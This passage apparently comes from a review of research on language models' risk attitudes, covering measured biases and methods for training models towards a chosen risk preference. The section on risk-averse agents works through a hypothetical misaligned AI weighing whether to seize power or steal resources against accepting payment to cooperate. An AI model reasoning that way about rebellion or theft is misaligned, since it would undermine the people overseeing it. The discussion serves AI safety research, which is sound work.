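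Randomness of this kind can produce a score of up to about 0.27, so it could explain the scores of 0.17 for tuned T5 and 0.24 for text-davinci-002 in the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues. Mistral's 0.29 is barely above that limit. Only text-davinci-003's score of 0.67 is clearly too high for randomness to explain.

The same problem affects the human benchmark. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review in which 78% of 143 studies found results consistent with the effect. It also describes later work that found little sign of a systematic effect when people valued the gambles instead of choosing between them.

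For newer models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Five of the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* nearly always took a gamble when its expected value was higher than the sure option's, so the guarantee can't have had much extra influence on their choices. Asking those models the paired questions with new amounts would test the effect directly.

### Small probabilities and probabilities in words

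People overweight tiny probabilities the most. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 0.1% chance of $5,000 is worth about $40, eight times its expected value. None of the four large models Bini and colleagues tested showed the full human pattern of buying the lottery ticket and paying to avoid the equivalent loss.

Results from newer models provide little evidence about how they treat such long odds. Tak and colleagues found nearly linear probability weighting in Qwen3-4B with thinking, but their main gambles used probabilities of 30% to 70%. The gambles in *The psychophysics of affect* were all coin flips, and the lowest probability in Ge and colleagues' study was 10%. A model could weigh all of these probabilities accurately and still overvalue a lottery ticket.

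Everyday advice often expresses probabilities in words such as "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank such phrases much as people do but assign them higher probabilities. To test whether this affects choices, Wang, Lin and colleagues first had each model choose between a numerical chance of a prize and one described in words. The numerical chance that the model found as attractive as the phrase showed what probability it assigned to that phrase. They then replaced the numerical probabilities in their lotteries with phrases of roughly the same meaning.

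When phrases replaced numerical probabilities, most models' utility curves changed little, but their loss aversion and probability weighting shifted more. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that models don't treat equivalent words and numbers alike. However, the phrases matched the numbers only approximately, because the researchers rescaled each pair of phrases so that their probabilities added up to 100%.

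Their formula also has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses the option it values more, so the shifts could come from vague words making the models' choices less consistent, without any change in loss aversion.

### Known and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion does not appear to have shrunk in newer models. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested chose the urn with known odds every time, whether red or black won the prize, so an assumption that the unknown urn held fewer red balls can't alone explain their choices. Qwen3-4B with thinking also strongly preferred known odds.

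Since choosing the known urn costs nothing in expected payoff, this preference could survive in a model however closely it follows expected value.

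## Training a model towards a chosen risk attitude

The caution and neutrality described so far were side effects of training for other purposes. Researchers have also deliberately trained models towards a risk attitude chosen in advance. The same training methods have made models cautious, nearly risk-neutral or risk-seeking, depending on which answers the researchers marked as right.

### From a utility function to training labels

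The researcher picks a utility function that represents the desired attitude, then generates many pairs of gambles and marks the one with the higher expected utility as the correct answer. Suppose the function is u(x) = √x, and the model must choose between a sure 6 tokens and a 50% chance of 20. The sure amount has a utility of √6, or about 2.45, and the gamble has an expected utility of half of √20, or about 2.24. The correct answer is therefore the sure 6, although the gamble's expected value is 10. If the sure amount were 4, with a utility of 2, the correct answer would be the gamble. The training data needs some questions where the sure amount is correct and some where the gamble is, because otherwise the model could learn to take the sure amount every time.

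The researcher then trains the model on the labels by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by direct preference optimization (DPO), with the other option as the rejected answer. Finally, the researcher tests the model on new gambles, preferably in forms that the training data didn't include.

### Six target attitudes

Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to the six small models whose risk attitudes they had already measured. Two of their targets were exponential utility functions, under which a chooser's caution about a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. The table gives each target's certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or $200, with an expected value of $150. The other columns show how often the trained models chose the labelled option, averaged over the six models.

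| Target | Certainty equivalent | SFT | DPO | DPO, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | $141 | 83% | 90% | 77% |
| Power utility, r = 0.29 | $144 | 84% | 90% | 79% |
| Power utility, r = 6 | $179 | 88% | 97% | 82% |
| Exponential utility, weak caution | $149.50 | 79% | 92% | 83% |
| Exponential utility, strong caution | $140 | 80% | 89% | 87% |
| Prospect theory, measured from $500 | $150.40 | 83% | 89% | 75% |

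The researchers chose the labels with a logistic choice rule that sometimes picked a less valuable option, so no model could be expected to score 100%. The target functions predicted 94% to almost 100% of the labels with two options, and 84% to almost 100% with four. DPO beat SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target.

High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model learned its target, since different attitudes often favour the same option. Comparing results for opposite targets gives better evidence. For example, one lottery offers a 60% chance of $500 and otherwise $200, and another offers a 30% chance of $1,000 and otherwise $50. Logarithmic utility favours the first, valuing the lotteries at about $347 and $123, while the risk-seeking function with r = 6 favours the second, valuing them at about $459 and $818. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched 92.2% of the logarithmic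 labels and 98.3% of the risk-seeking ones. A model that made the same choices after both kinds of training could reach those scores only if the targets disagreed on less than a tenth of the questions, and they probably disagree far more often.

The trained attitude carried over less well to decisions that didn't involve money. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the risk-seeking version was the most willing to take financial risks, but the versions differed much less on health, recreation, ethics and social risks. The risk-seeking version also rated risky activities as less dangerous, so training seems to have changed beliefs about danger as well as the intended preference.

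Wang and colleagues also tried to convey the targets by including up to 40 labelled choices in the prompt, but the models matched the target no better than they did without examples. Instructions to act as a cautious or aggressive investor, however, had clearly shifted the same models' questionnaire scores. Such an instruction indicates a direction, whereas the model has to work out a formula from the 40 examples. Ouyang and colleagues report that earlier training can also interfere, because caution from ethical tuning can persist when a prompt asks for risk-taking.

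A model advising many clients would need more than one attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' choices suited the risk preferences of the people described in the prompt. The models made reasonable decisions in simple situations but did worse in more complex ones.

### Removing caution from Llama

Buchanan and Foster tried to give Llama 3.1 8B an exact strength of risk aversion, β. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" should be at the target β, then adjusted the weights to bring the actual gap closer to that. The last column of the table below shows what each measured β implies for a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%.

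| Version | Target β | Measured β | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | none | 0.0091 | 0.9% |
| Moderately cautious | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 5.6% |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 9.9% |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within their 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are about 3.5 and 4 of their reported standard errors from the estimates. These misses are too small to matter in practice. Both targets were less cautious than the original model, so the experiment shows that training can remove an assistant's caution, but not whether the same method can add it.

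Reaching the target β also didn't guarantee consistent choices. With an earlier training recipe, the nearly risk-neutral version had almost the same β but scored only 0.36 out of 1 on the test that adds an inferior third portfolio. The final recipe penalized such inconsistencies directly and raised the score to 0.95. The test portfolios were new, but the wording was the same as in training, so these results don't show whether the attitude extends to other kinds of decision.

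### The case for risk-averse agents

Some AI safety researchers want to make models more cautious about their own resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, that could either cooperate with people for pay or try to seize power. If the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of success, it would prefer to cooperate only if offered more than half the universe's resources. A risk-averse AI with the same odds might cooperate for very little.

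Suppose its utility for a wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. A 50% chance of controlling everything then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers the promise when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds when x is above about $393. The argument depends on the AI considering payment more likely than successful rebellion. If it put the chance of payment at 49%, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that the approach would fail with an AI that was almost certain of winning, but expects less powerful systems to come first.

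Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because it can lead the AI to steal a small amount when theft is the safer bet. With the formula's coefficient of 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would steal the $10. The goal is therefore a particular degree of risk aversion rather than a preference for the safest option.

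Developers could safely offer real gambles only at low stakes, so the caution would have to carry over to much larger ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on small gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose the safer "cooperate" option about 2% of the time before training, about 70% after SFT and 52% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues consider this generalization too inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard.

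SFT did better than DPO here, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that this SFT data contained worked answers, which can teach a model how to calculate expected utility as well as which letter to choose.

### Training a character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the same attitude without training on menus of numerical gambles. They wrote "constitutions" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the exponential utility formula. The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student model, without the constitution, responded to 960 open-ended situations about topics such as personal finance and computing budgets. Training then moved the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

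The researchers used two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion. All four followed the constitution readily when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students, without the constitution in their prompts, nearly matched their teachers on the main tests. The Qwen students improved much less.

The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first 2 million tokens, then became much more cautious. Stopping at 1 million tokens would have made the method look ineffective on them. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. In all four models, describing what the model is like worked better than giving step-by-step procedures, and adding worked examples usually made results worse.

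In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but only weakly to decisions about lives saved or a user's money. The weak effect on a user's money may be a success, because under the constitution the model should be cautious only with its own resources and otherwise follow the user's preferences.

Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which the constitution didn't specify. Their general knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the originals.

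Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the trained preferences are coherent enough to support deals with an AI. A model that accepts payment under one wording and rejects it under another can't be relied on to keep cooperating. After training, both Qwen models scored lower on a measure of how decisive their preferences were. The score fell about as much in control versions, including one trained to take on the character of a mineral enthusiast with no stated attitude to risk, so the drop probably came from this kind of training in general rather than from the risk-averse content.

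### Steering internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, steering raised the rate of cooperative choices from 2% to 39%, while SFT reached 70%. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama, so how well it works may depend heavily on the model.

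### A changed preference or a learned answer format

A model can pass many of these tests with a shortcut. One published question gives a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 with a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 with a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The target utility function is almost flat above a few hundred dollars, so the two gains have nearly equal utility and the first option is better because it has the smaller chance of loss. A model that had only learned to pick the option less likely to lose money would also answer correctly.

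Dhoot and colleagues include a separate set of questions to detect excessive caution, but a wrong answer to the published example doesn't show whether the model is too cautious or not cautious enough. The correct option is an 82% chance of $749. The other usually pays about $2,000, with a 14% chance of nothing and a 6% chance of $10.50. An extremely cautious model would choose the second option because it is less likely to pay nothing. A risk-neutral model would also choose it, because its expected value is $1,670, compared with $614 for the correct option.

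Changing the form of the decision revealed more about what the models had learned. The researchers replaced numerical odds with words, hid the choice inside a larger task, asked the model to act through a software tool, or let it divide a budget freely. When there was no menu of options, models trained directly on menus often answered in their training format and put the whole budget into the gamble, so they had at least partly learned how to answer one kind of question.

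The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time across four changed formats, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on menus. The character-training figures probably overstate its effect, because each comes from the best of twelve versions. On the Gemma models, menu training did as well as character training or better.

A further test is whether caution changes with the stakes as the target requires. With a coefficient of 0.01, the certainty equivalents for an even chance of a prize or nothing are as follows:

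| Prize | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 | 98% |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | 76% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | 14% |

A model that had learned only to prefer safe options would be too cautious about the $10 prize, while one that had learned power utility would have the same share in every row. Testing ladders of sure amounts at all three stakes, in several formats, could show which of these a model had learned. In a related test with gambles close to the target's point of indifference, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time, so it had learned general caution but not the intended degree.

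The trained attitude should also persist when a model reasons before choosing. Dhoot and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode in all their tests of risk preference. Repeating the tests with thinking on would show whether the models still choose cautiously or return to maximizing expected value when they reason at length.
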